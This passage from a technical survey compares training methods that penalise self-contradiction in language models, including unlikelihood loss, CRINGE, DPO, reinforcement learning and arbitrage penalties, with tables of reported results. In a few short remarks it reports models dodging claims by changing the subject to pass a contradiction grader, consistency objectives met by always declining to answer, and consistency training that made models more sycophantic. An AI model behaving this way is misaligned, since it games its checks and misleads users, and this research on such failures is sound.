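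The unlikelihood loss has little effect on words the model was already unlikely to write. For a word with probability 0.01, it lowers the word's score by only 0.01 per step, whereas directly lowering the log-probability would lower it by 0.99.

### From 18% to 78%

Li and colleagues took their examples from Dialogue NLI. Crowdworkers had reduced sentences from a set of chats to a subject, a relation and an object, which determined the labels for pairs of sentences. This gave about 310,000 acceptable pairs for likelihood training and 110,000 contradictory pairs for the penalty.

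They tested the resulting model on two tasks. In the two-sentence task, the model saw one sentence and two possible replies, one acceptable and one contradictory, and the reply with the lower perplexity counted as its choice. In the full-dialogue task, it saw a whole conversation, including a few lines describing the speaker. A model that chose at random would be right half the time. The "before" columns show results for a model trained only on Reddit and ordinary chats.

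| | Two sentences, before | Two sentences, after | Full dialogue, before | Full dialogue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the entailed reply (%) | 72 | 96 | – | – |
| Chose the loosely entailed reply (%) | 41 | 85 | 66.5 | 89.0 |
| Chose the neutral reply (%) | 18 | 78 | 36.8 | 69.8 |
| Perplexity of contradictory replies | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| Perplexity of loosely entailed replies | 17.5 | 26.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 |
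| Perplexity of neutral replies | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Perplexity of ordinary chats | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.8 |

("Loosely entailed" replies share a subject, relation and object with the first sentence but never occurred in the same conversation as it, so they fit less naturally.)

The original model gave a neutral reply a higher probability than a contradictory one only 18% of the time, compared with 78% after training. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose slightly, from 11.4 to 11.9. It rose by half on loosely entailed replies, even though they were among the positive examples. Like contradictions, these replies repeat the subject of the first sentence, so the penalty on contradictions probably lowered their probability too.

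Perplexity is an average per word, so the differences add up over a sentence. At the average values in the table, a five-word contradictory reply became about three million times less probable in the two-sentence task, but only about 17 times less probable in the full-dialogue task. In the full-dialogue task, the model also still ranked the contradiction above the neutral reply in 30% of pairs. That task involves comparing the reply with many more sentences. Its labels are also less reliable, because the researchers inferred them by matching sentences in the conversation to the Dialogue NLI pairs.

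Li and colleagues' examples suggest that the model did more than learn to avoid certain words. After a speaker said they disliked running, the trained model gave "I love running" a perplexity of 226.9 and "I despise running" a perplexity of 9.4. When the speaker said they liked running, the perplexities were 3.1 and 247.1. A model that had only learned to avoid the word "love" would have given "I love running" a high perplexity in both cases.

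### What else could explain the gain

The model in the "before" columns had not been trained on the Dialogue NLI data. The later model had been trained on this type of sentence pair, with both positive examples and the penalty, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these three changes. The experiment did not include a model trained on the positive examples alone.

The perplexities partly answer this question. In the two-sentence task, every kind of acceptable reply became slightly less probable, so the model must have chosen them more often because the probability of contradictory replies fell further. Likelihood training on good replies can also make contradictory ones less probable, as with "despise" above, but a twentyfold rise in their perplexity would be surprising without a penalty. In the full-dialogue task, the perplexity of acceptable replies fell by about a tenth and that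 of contradictory replies less than doubled, so the positive examples may account for a good part of the improvement.

A bigger limitation is that the model only ranked sentences the researchers supplied. People judged generated text only for the parts of the study on repetition and vocabulary, and nobody counted the contradictions in replies the model wrote itself. In the invented example, the model would score perfectly after seven steps on a test that compared "I love running" with "I despise running" (0.08 against 0.10), even though it wrote "I adore running" 83% of the time.

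The comparison with neutral replies also makes the original model look worse than it was. A neutral sentence is often unrelated to what came before, so a good model of conversation should give it low probability. The original model could give a contradictory reply a higher probability than an irrelevant one and still be unlikely to write either.

In *BoB*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2021) evaluated replies that a chatbot generated. They started from the example of a version of GPT-2 that had a son in junior high school according to its profile, but answered a question about children with "No kids". They built a chatbot with a separate component for checking replies against the profile, and trained that component with the unlikelihood loss on about 130,000 contradictions from general NLI data. In both human and automatic evaluations, its replies were more consistent with the profile than those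 of strong competing models. This is encouraging because few of the training sentences can have looked like chat. But the competing models also had a different design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unlikelihood loss.

### The same questions with and without the penalty

Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022) make a fairer comparison in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*. They converted 2,000 NLI items into 8,000 short exchanges. In one, the chatbot has said it is in North Carolina, and the user asks whether it is in South Carolina. The positive example is "No, I'm in North Carolina" and the negative example is "Yes, I'm in South Carolina". They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot on these exchanges with a penalty weight of 0, 1 or 10. At weight 0, the model learned from the same positive examples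 without the penalty.

For each test question they generated ten candidate replies with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable complete replies. A classifier then labelled every candidate as a yes or a no. The researchers looked at the whole list because filtering candidates with a detector, as Nie and colleagues did, works only if at least one good candidate is left. They defined two measures. If $Q$ is the set of questions and $Q'$ the set of those with at least one consistent candidate,

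$$\text{Certainty}=\frac{|Q'|}{|Q|},\qquad \text{Variety}=\frac{1}{|Q'|}\sum_{q\in Q'}\frac{\text{consistent candidates for } q}{\text{all candidates for } q}$$

Certainty is the share of lists that contain at least one consistent reply. Variety is the average share of consistent replies within those lists. The table gives both as percentages, separately for questions whose right answer was yes and those whose right answer was no.

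| | Certainty, "yes" | Certainty, "no" | Variety, "yes" | Variety, "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.6 | 76.8 | 82.4 | 73.7 |
| Positive examples only (weight 0) | 100.0 | 99.6 | 40.6 | 75.9 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| Penalty weight 10 | 91.0 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 96.8 |

Multiplying the two measures gives the share of all candidates that were consistent. With positive examples only, that share was 41% for "yes" questions and 76% for "no" questions. With a penalty weight of 10, it was 88% and 91%. This comparison is much better evidence for the penalty than the 2019 result, because the positive examples were the same with and without the penalty.

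Training on the positive examples alone helped surprisingly little, and it left the model worse on the "yes" questions than before. The model seems to have learned what these replies look like, half starting with "yes" and half with "no", without learning to check the earlier statement. A negative example with the wrong opening word makes the difference between the two answers explicit. (In the invented example, the positive example was more effective than the negative one, but there the model had only one context to deal with.)

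The penalty lowered certainty, though. With positive examples only, almost every list contained a consistent reply, while with the penalty, between 6% and 10% of lists had none. The near-perfect scores at weight 0 mostly reflect lists that contain both a yes and a no, which are bound to include a consistent reply. The penalty made the model favor one answer in each list, usually the right one. When it favored the wrong one, all ten candidates tended to be wrong. At weight 10, such lists account for about three quarters of the contradictory candidates on "yes" questions and two thirds on "no" questions, and no filter can repair them. Generating more candidates probably wouldn't help much either.

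Some details of the method weaken the result a little. The classifier agreed with human labels on 92.1% of the replies it could classify. The researchers also dropped any question for which one of the ten candidates was ambiguous, which removed 17% of "yes" questions at weight 10 but only 4% at weight 0. This difference is too small to explain the improvement. Even if every missing candidate had been contradictory at weight 10 and consistent at weight 0, the model trained with the penalty would still have had the larger share of consistent candidates on both types of question.

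A more serious problem is that the test was narrow. The test questions came from different NLI items, but the researchers built them from the same templates as the training questions, and the first word of the reply nearly always determined whether it was contradictory. The study shows that a penalty can teach a model to answer this type of question consistently, but it provides little evidence about contradictions that arise unprompted in the middle of a long reply.

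### Penalising the answer that "not" rules out

*Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) applied the unlikelihood loss to BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks. BERT often completed both "The capital of Cuba is ..." and "The capital of Cuba is not ..." with "Havana".

The researchers needed sentences in which a particular word was certain to be wrong, so they used a program to negate sentences from Wikipedia. A native speaker checked 100 of the negated sentences and found 94 correct. The researchers then gave BERT each original sentence followed by its negated version. After "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ...", they penalized BERT for predicting "soul". To limit side effects, they also trained it to keep its old predictions for unaltered sentences.

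The test used negated facts that were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of blanks where the model's first choice was the answer that "not" ruled out, averaged over four sets of facts.

| | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original BERT | 9.0 |
| Trained only to keep its old predictions | 8.0 |
| Penalty, without the original sentence as context | 8.1 |
| Penalty, with the original sentence as context | 3.9 |

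Unlike Li and colleagues' work, this study included a control that was trained further without the penalty. The further training alone produced about a fifth of the improvement, and the penalty produced the rest. BERT's accuracy on the ordinary versions of the facts changed by no more than half a point on any set.

Without the original sentence as context, the penalty did no better than no penalty at all, because a negated sentence from Wikipedia is not obviously false on its own. If a text says that someone did not advocate navigational improvements on a river, the word "improvements" is a mistake only if an earlier sentence says that they did.

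Before training, BERT gave "Apple" a probability of about 17% and "Microsoft" about 6% as completions of "iOS is not developed by ...". After training, "Apple" had fallen to about 5% and "Microsoft" had risen to about 17%. The probability moved to a word that was already likely, as expected from the gradient. This did no harm here, because almost any company other than Apple makes the sentence true. But when a speaker has said that they dislike running, most of the likely alternatives to "love" are just as wrong.

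But the improvement was not robust. With the larger version of BERT, the same settings slightly increased the error rate. A learning rate ten times higher reduced errors from 9.2% to 7.7%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary facts, by more than five points on two of the four sets. Later training could also undo the benefit. After further training on a small NLI dataset, the model trained with the penalty scored 74.5% on questions with negation, compared with 65.5% for ordinary BERT. After training on the two large NLI datasets, its advantage shrank to 1.8 and 0.3 points. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the model lost what it had learned about negation. A developer who applies a penalty early in training should therefore measure contradictions again at the end.

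### Side effects of a heavy penalty

The penalty applies to every word of a contradictory reply, although often only one word causes the contradiction. In the near-copy of the complaint about real estate, only "fifteen" was wrong. The penalty pushes each word down in proportion to its probability, so it pushed "fifteen" down weakly and predictable words, such as "estate" after "real", strongly. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about prepositions, punctuation and fixed phrases, to which a model gives the highest probability. Penalising them damages the model's fluency.

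Words that occur in both good and bad replies are a particular problem. Suppose that the acceptable and the contradictory reply to the same sentence both start with "I". Likelihood training pushes the probability of "I" up and the penalty pushes it down. For a word with probability $p$ in both, the combined loss is

$$-\log p-\alpha\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p=1/(1+\alpha)$. With a weight of 1, training would settle at 0.5 for a word that ought to be nearly certain. With a weight of 10, it would settle at 0.09. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, give these strong downward pushes on shared words as one reason why language breaks easily after unlikelihood training. They recommend the method for good and bad replies that have few words in common. That is an awkward condition for contradictions, which tend to reuse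 the words of the sentence they contradict. In their own experiment on conversations, unlikelihood training gave a higher perplexity than likelihood training alone, but the damage was limited because most of the probabilities were small.

If the penalised word's probability is above the same threshold, $1/(1+\alpha)$, training raises the scores of all the words that occur in neither example, along with the correct word's score. A heavier penalty lowers the threshold, so this happens more often. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) argues that above the threshold the model may fail to learn the correct word properly. However, training still raises the correct word's score, so the problem is more that its competitors' scores rise too. In the invented example, a weight of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, and "love" starts at 0.60, so the score of "adore" rises at the first step even when training includes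 "despise" as a positive example.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of the weight in another part of their study, where they penalised words that the model used more often than people do. Raising the weight from 1 to 1,000 brought the use of common words down to the human level but raised perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4. When people were asked which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time, they significantly preferred the models with weights of 10 and 100 to the original, but had no significant preference for those with weights of 1 and 1,000. The best weight for contradictions may be quite different, but a developer can also look for it by trying several weights and having people read the output.

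### A test on a newer model

The models in these experiments are small and old, but Yoon and colleagues also used their negated questions to try unlikelihood training on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model from 2025. They penalised the original answer ("Madrid") after the negated question ("What is not the capital of Spain?"). The penalty had a weight of 0.01, and another term, with a weight of 4, kept the model's answers to ordinary questions unchanged.

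The penalty sharply raised the measure it targeted, which was how often the model changed its answer. On new questions from the same source as the training data, that rate rose from 58.1% to 99.95%. On five other sets of questions, including logic puzzles and questions about images, it rose from 46.9% to 89.4%. The average score on four tests of general ability changed by less than 0.1 points.

The new answers were often poor, though. The share of changed answers that were of the right kind, such as a city when the question asked about a capital, fell from 99.7% before training to 54.0% after. The share of questions on which the model gave a different answer of the right kind fell from 58% to 54% on the training source and rose from 45% to 52% on the other sets. An answer that isn't a city doesn't contradict "Madrid", so a count of contradictions would show near-complete success even though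 someone who wanted a sensible answer would have gained very little.

Training on positive examples alone failed in another way. The researchers used ordinary likelihood training to train a second copy of Gemma on suitable alternatives, which were answers to other questions of the same type. The model changed its answer 96.8% of the time and always gave one of the right kind, but it had learned to rely on a few answers. Within a typical group of questions, about 92% of its answers were the same. When a question excluded that common answer, the model changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before training.

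Yoon and colleagues got a better balance between changing answers and keeping them usable by giving the model a target for every word in the vocabulary. They measured how "not" already shifted the model's scores, exaggerated that shift until a different answer had the highest score, and trained the model to match the result. The model then changed its answer 96.6% of the time on the training source and 85.0% on the other sets, where the unlikelihood penalty had reached a slightly higher 89.4%. At least 97% of the new answers were of the right kind, far more than with the penalty.

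## Training by comparison and by reward

The unlikelihood penalty lowers the probability of a bad reply without indicating a better one. That may be why Gemma so often gave the wrong kind of answer to Yoon and colleagues' negated questions. Later methods compare the bad reply with others, such as a likely alternative or the model's other attempts, and a few score the answers to several questions together.

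### A likely alternative for every bad word

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, start from the same kind of negative example as unlikelihood training. For each word of a contradictory reply, their program takes the five words that the model considers most probable at that point, leaving out the bad word itself. It picks one of the five at random, in proportion to their probabilities. If $s^-$ is the model's score for the bad word and $s^+$ its score for the alternative, the loss is

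$$\log\bigl(1+e^{\,s^--s^+}\bigr)$$

The loss on a negative example is large when the bad word scores higher than the alternative and close to zero when it scores far lower. Each training step lowers the bad word's score and raises the alternative's by the same amount. Positive examples get ordinary likelihood training, and a weight sets the balance between the two kinds of training.

The alternative is the model's own guess, so it can be just as bad. In the invented example about running, "love" had a probability of 0.60, "adore" 0.30 and "despise" 0.10. If "love" is the bad word, the program picks "adore" three times out of four, and one step of size 1 then leaves the probability of a contradiction at 0.90. When it picks "despise", the probability falls to 0.70.

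The method's second stage deals with this problem by adding new examples as the model changes, instead of relying on a fixed collection. The trained model replies to the prompts in the training data, a classifier labels each reply as good or bad, and the researchers train the model again with these replies added. If the model has switched from "love" to "adore", its new replies will contain "adore", and the classifier can label them as negative examples.

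Adolphs and colleagues tried this on a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, using the contradictory and acceptable conversations in DECODE. They graded the replies with a contradiction detector. To check that the chatbot could still hold an ordinary conversation, they also measured how many words its replies shared with human replies in a different set of chats.

| | Replies the detector passed (%) | Word overlap with human replies (F1) |
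|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 79.3 | 18.0 |
| Detector picks among candidate replies | 87.0 | 17.1 |
| Unlikelihood training | 92.3 | 18.0 |
| CRINGE, one round | 95.3 | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 96.5 | 18.4 |

The share of flagged replies fell from 20.7% to 7.7% with unlikelihood training, and to 4.7% with one round of CRINGE. Those two versions learned from the same examples, so the comparison is fair. Repeating CRINGE lowered the share to 3.5%, but it used extra examples from the model's own replies. The comparison with the original chatbot again mixes the effects of positive and negative examples.

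Nobody read the replies to count the contradictions, which is a serious gap. In a parallel experiment on toxic replies, the classifier that labelled the extra training data also graded the final result. The researchers probably did the same for contradictions, so some of the second round's gain may consist of replies that the classifier misjudges. They confirmed the improvement in toxicity with an unrelated classifier but report no such check for contradictions, although Nie and colleagues had already found that a detector can greatly overstate the improvement in replies it helped to select.

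The sample replies suggest that part of the gain also comes from avoiding claims, since a reply that claims nothing can't contradict anything. In one conversation, a speaker looks forward to gambling in Las Vegas and gets a friendly warning about going broke. The original chatbot, replying as that speaker, claims not to gamble much. The CRINGE version agrees with the warning and asks what the other person does in their free time. Several other samples also end by changing the subject. The word-overlap score might not reflect this habit because it comes from different conversations.

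### Contradictions made from noise

In *Mitigating Contradictions in Dialogue Based on Contrastive Learning*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2022) generate contradictory replies to avoid depending on a limited collection of labelled ones. The chatbot BlenderBot converts the conversation so far into lists of numbers and generates a reply from them. A small network adds noise to these numbers, and the chatbot replies from the distorted version. A detector trained on general NLI pairs then scores how strongly the reply contradicts the real conversation. The network receives more reward for more contradictory replies, so it learns which distortions make the chatbot contradict itself.

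The chatbot then learns to tell the distorted conversation from the real one. Let $M$ represent the real conversation, $\hat M$ the distorted one, $M'$ any other conversation in the same batch and $H$ the correct reply. The function $f$ is large when two representations are similar. The added loss is

$$-\log\frac{f(M,H)}{f(M,H)+f(\hat M,H)+\sum_{M'}f(M',H)}$$

which is small when the correct reply fits the real conversation much better than any of the others. The negative example here is a distorted context, not a bad reply.

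This study measured contradictions directly and tested the effect of the distorted conversations separately. It used conversations from DECODE that are known to invite contradictions, and a detector trained on DECODE flagged 42.2% of the original chatbot's replies. Training that contrasted each conversation only with unrelated ones gave 40.8%. Adding the distorted conversations as negative examples reduced this to 38.5%, while instead adding a slightly altered conversation as an extra positive example gave 39.3%. With both additions, the rate was 34.9%. The 2.3-point drop from adding only the distorted conversations could partly be chance, but the combination clearly helped.

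Three people also compared replies to 50 conversations. They judged the trained chatbot better than the original in 25.3% of comparisons and worse in 9.3%, and saw no difference in the rest.

### Pairs of replies

In preference training, each example contains two replies to the same prompt $x$, one marked as better. For contradictions, the better reply $y^+$ might be "No, I'm in North Carolina" and the worse one $y^-$ "Yes, I'm in South Carolina". Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version from 2023, compares the model with a frozen copy made before training. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), which uses DPO to teach models how to handle conflicting instructions, defines the log probability ratio

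$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{reference}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for the reply and $\pi_{\text{reference}}$ is the frozen copy's. The ratio is positive if training has made the reply more probable. DPO minimises the average over all pairs of

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)\,]\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

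The constant $\beta$, often 0.1, sets how closely the model should stay to the frozen copy. At the start, both log ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the better reply and halving that of the worse one reduces the loss only to 0.63. Reducing it to 0.1 would require shifting the odds between the two replies by a factor of about six billion, or roughly three per word for replies of 20 words.

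DPO avoids one of the side effects of unlikelihood training. If both replies begin with the same words, those words contribute equally to the two ratios and cancel out, so training leaves a shared opening such as "I" alone. If the replies differ only in that one says "fifteen" where the other says "12", training affects the number and also the words after it, because those words follow different text.

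In the invented example, training on a pair with "despise" as the better word and "love" as the worse one would raise the score of "despise" and lower that of "love". The score of "adore" would stay the same, so it would fall relative to that of "despise". CRINGE has the same effect when it happens to pick the right alternative, whereas DPO gets that alternative from the data. But DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so training can also reduce the loss by making both replies less probable.

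### Grading the model's own samples

The pairs usually come from a fixed collection. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies throughout training and a grader scores each one, for example +1 for a good reply and −1 for a bad one. Training then adjusts the model to raise its average score. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separate this into two parts, one that makes good samples more probable and one that makes bad samples less probable. In their analysis of the second part, a word $n$ in a bad sample and any other word $j$ change their scores in proportion to

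$$-p_n(1-p_n)\ \text{ for word } n,\qquad +\,p_n\,p_j\ \text{ for every other word } j$$

These are the changes that the unlikelihood loss makes, multiplied by $1-p_n$. This extra factor is small for predictable words, so a model can learn from a bad reply without unlearning the ordinary phrases in it. For example, if "estate" has a probability of 0.99 after "real", unlikelihood training lowers its score by 0.99 per step, while the reinforcement learning penalty lowers it by about 0.01.

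Most of the lost probability still goes to the most likely alternatives, such as "adore". But the samples always come from the current model, so once "adore" becomes its most likely word, most samples will contain it and the grader will penalise it too.

This works only while the model still produces bad samples. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out that an improving model rarely samples the outputs that most need a penalty. They train a second model to find outputs that the first model might still write and the grader scores badly, then directly lower the probability of those outputs. In a small demonstration, a version of GPT-2 added two tokens to "This man is a". Standard methods soon reduced the probability of swear words but then made little further progress. The new method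 kept reducing it with almost no effect on the average score, though each step takes about twice as much computation.

They did not test contradictions, but rare contradictions would raise the same problem. The grader's false alarms could also outnumber the real contradictions, in which case most penalties would fall on harmless replies. Searching for badly scored outputs would find more real contradictions, but also more of the grader's mistakes.

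### What negative examples add

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on 7,500 maths problems using only the model's own correct answers, only its wrong answers, or both. The table shows the percentage of test problems the model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
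| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both (standard method, PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

Penalising wrong answers alone thus achieved nearly all of the improvement on the first attempt. Training on correct answers alone made the model concentrate on solutions it had already found and lose some others. On harder competition problems (AIME 2025), training on correct answers alone gave the best result for one attempt, 11.6% against 10.0% for penalising wrong answers alone, but it did worse than penalising wrong answers alone when the model had 256 attempts.

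The penalty could work without positive examples because the model could already produce the right answer to nearly every problem at least some of the time, so lowering the probability of wrong answers raised the probability of the right one. Penalizing a contradictory reply doesn't guarantee a consistent one, because the next most likely reply may also contradict the context.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the contribution of negative examples in another way. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B, an open model, on school science questions with correct answers, and another on the same questions with wrong answers. Both copies used ordinary likelihood training. To answer a multiple-choice question, the combined system chose the option with the highest value of

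$$\log p_{\text{correct}}(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})-\log p_{\text{wrong}}(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})$$

where the two probabilities come from the two copies. An option scores well if the second copy finds it unlikely as a wrong answer.

Mistral-7B answered 60.0% of the questions correctly before training and 66.3% after training on correct answers. The combined system reached 81.2%. Most of this gain came from going from 64 to 128 wrong answers, which added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one. The system did about as well when the researchers replaced the copy trained on correct answers with the untrained model, so the correct answers contributed little.

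The system learned most from plausible wrong answers. For a question about which substance is a compound, the wrong answer could be "salt water", an option from the same question, or it could be an answer to another science question or a phrase from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano". Accuracy was highest with wrong options from the same question, but even the unrelated phrases brought it to about 70%.

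Hamdan and Yuret's likelihood measurements explain the advantage of training on near-misses. Training on correct answers made those answers more probable and unrelated text less probable, but it barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong answers. The copy trained on wrong answers separated plausible wrong answers from correct ones, even though its fine-tuning included no correct answers. A few hundred mistakes can't contain much of the science in the test, so they must have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

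On a second test, HellaSwag, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 96.3%. That result is less convincing because a language model wrote the wrong options and people wrote the right ones, so the second copy may just have learned to recognise machine-written text.

Near-misses are easy to find for contradictions, such as "fifteen years" in place of "12 years". *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, for use as negative examples. A developer could train a model to write contradictions in the same way, if people checked that the statements really conflicted.

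Zhu and colleagues, like Hamdan and Yuret, measured correct answers rather than contradictions, and a model can improve on one without improving on the other. Training on wrong answers alone kept the variety of Qwen's output close to its original level, which helps someone who can make 256 attempts and check them. But a model that still produces several answers to a question is also more likely to give different ones in different sessions. Hamdan and Yuret's system can't easily write text, so it shows how much information negative examples contain but not how a penalty would affect a chatbot.

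A theoretical result also supports using negative examples. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a detector that receives a stream of true statements and must determine whether a model ever produces a false one. The detector succeeds if its verdict eventually becomes and remains correct. The paper proves that this is as hard as identifying the complete set of truths from examples, which is impossible for many collections of candidate sets. If the stream also includes false statements labelled as false, success is always possible.

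Suppose numbers stand in for statements, and the "true" numbers are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit. The model produces every whole number. A detector has seen many true numbers, the largest of them 100. If it approves the model and the limit is 100, no later true example will reveal the mistake. If it rejects the model and there is no limit, seeing 101 next won't reveal the mistake either, because the limit could be 101. With examples labelled true or false, the detector can approve the model until it sees a number marked false.

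The theorem puts no bound on how many examples the detector needs, and assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with its label. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves a more practical result for the related task of identifying the set itself, where the chance of error can fall exponentially as the number of random examples of both kinds grows. Both results are about false statements, but a detector can recognise some contradictions by logic alone, without knowing which claim is false. The theorem therefore doesn't show that learning to avoid contradictions requires negative examples.

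### Scoring several answers together

The methods above grade one reply at a time, so they can't penalise two answers that conflict only with each other. Pres and colleagues propose an objective that does. For related questions $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the model answers each one separately, and a function $\phi$ gives the whole set of answers a score of 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training maximises

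$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the model's sampled answers. With this scoring, the second term is minus the contradiction rate, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The first term, $\mathcal{L}$, is an ordinary objective such as the likelihood of correct answers.

The ordinary term is necessary because consistency alone has trivial solutions. The comparison of Lyon and Nice shows why. If the model says yes to the original question with probability $p$ and to the swapped one with probability $q$, the consistency term is

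$$-\bigl[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\bigr]$$

The consistency term reaches its maximum of zero when the model always says that Lyon is larger or always says that Nice is. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $1-2q$, so training raises $p$ whenever $q$ is below one half, regardless of which city is actually larger. The term therefore makes the model more confident in the answer it already leans towards. If the model may also decline to answer, it can avoid every contradiction by always declining.

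Pres and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest training for consistency and helpfulness together, or adding consistency training at the end with a limit on how far the model may drift. They also reply to other practical objections, including that their proposal only moves the difficulty to choosing $\phi$ and collecting related questions. They answer that judging whether two replies agree is much easier than writing consistent replies, and that current models can both judge the replies and write the questions. This is convincing for swapped comparisons, which a short program can judge, but less so for free text, where judge models raise many false alarms.

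Another objection is that consistency training could make a model rigid where it ought to adapt to context. Pres and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows when this happens, but argue that a more predictable model would be worth some loss of accuracy in high-stakes work. They also acknowledge that larger, more general models have often overtaken those with structure built in by hand, but reply that a training objective constrains only a model's behaviour, not its design. They accept that consistency training can have bad effects, citing a 2026 experiment in which it made models built for the test more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user.

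Four of the proposal's nine authors and another colleague tried the idea in June 2026. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train a model so that its descriptions of its own behaviour match that behaviour. The model describes how it handles a type of request in one session and handles a request of that type in another. A program or a judge model scores how well the description fits the behaviour, and reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward. The researchers can change the descriptions, the behaviour or both.

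In the first experiment, a model learned to simulate 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 50 of the coins, it also learned to state the probability. For another 40, its only further training was a reward for stating a probability that matched its own simulated tosses. It got no training in stating probabilities for the last ten. On those ten, the $R^2$ between stated and simulated probabilities rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

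The second experiment tested refusals of harmful requests. When a separate model used the descriptions to predict refusals, its score rose from 36% before training on the descriptions to 92% after. This is good evidence because a vague description might satisfy a judge but would be useless for predicting refusals. Training the behaviour to match the descriptions cut the failure rate on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5% without substantially increasing refusals of harmless requests.

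Self-CTRL doesn't measure contradictions as defined here. A model that says it refuses certain requests and then complies is inconsistent in the everyday sense, but it hasn't made two conflicting claims. The paper does show that rewarding agreement between separate sessions can make a model more consistent, and that the improvement can extend to cases outside the training data.

### Arbitrage profit as a training penalty

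Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 train a model against contradictions and then count those that remain. Yoon and colleagues did so for negated questions. Others have worked on stated probabilities, where arbitrage profit can serve directly as a penalty.

Andrews proposes adding this profit to the training loss but reports no experiment. A program would invent events with known logical relations, ask the model about each one and calculate the profit. A second model could look for sets of events on which the first is incoherent. Andrews also notes that a model Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained only to forecast accurately became more coherent on Paleka and colleagues' tests, so a direct penalty may not always be necessary.

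Dragonevskiy has tried the penalty on small models. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and took its probabilities from the first word of its answer. A control version trained only on true and false facts. The other version had an added penalty for two kinds of conflict:

$$\frac{|p(A)+p(\text{not }A)-1|}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|p_1(A)-p_2(A)|}{2}$$

The second compares the model's probabilities for the same claim in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English.

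In the first attempt, the penalty almost eliminated conflicts between claims and their negations, but two of the four training runs ruined the model's accuracy. Dragonevskiy found that this happened when the model either gave everything a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but factually wrong. These are the trivial solutions that Pres and colleagues warn about.

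For claims whose truth was known, the next version added an anchor, which penalized the squared difference between each probability and the truth (1 or 0). The table shows arbitrage profits on claims that were not in the training data.

| Training | Claim and negation (median) | Two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 |
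| Facts, anchor and arbitrage penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

A profit of 0.282 means that the probabilities of a claim and its negation typically added up to 0.56 more or less than 1. With the anchor and the penalty, the typical gap was 0.003. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for the control, so the model became more coherent without losing accuracy. The anchor alone accounts for part of the improvement on negations but none of the improvement on the two formats, which must have come from the arbitrage penalty. Training on facts alone made the model slightly less coherent.

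The same method worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. The median profit on negations fell from 0.086 to almost zero, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076, so some claims still had large conflicts. Dragonevskiy also tested a Russian phrase for negation that the training had not used. The profit there was 0.0052, against 0.126 for the control. That is a large improvement, but the profit was still hundreds of times higher than on the familiar phrase, so part of what the model learned was specific to the wording.

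With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one run in four lost accuracy despite the anchor. Four other runs with a weaker penalty or a stronger anchor all stayed accurate, which suggests that developers will have to adjust the strength of the penalty and the anchor for each model. All of these tests used short claims made from templates. For free text, a program would first have to find the related claims, and one experiment made limited progress on this. A small network chose how to bet against the model without knowing which claims were related. It learned to place 75% of its stakes on genuine conflicts, up from about half at the start.

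## Checking whether the contradictions are gone or only harder to see

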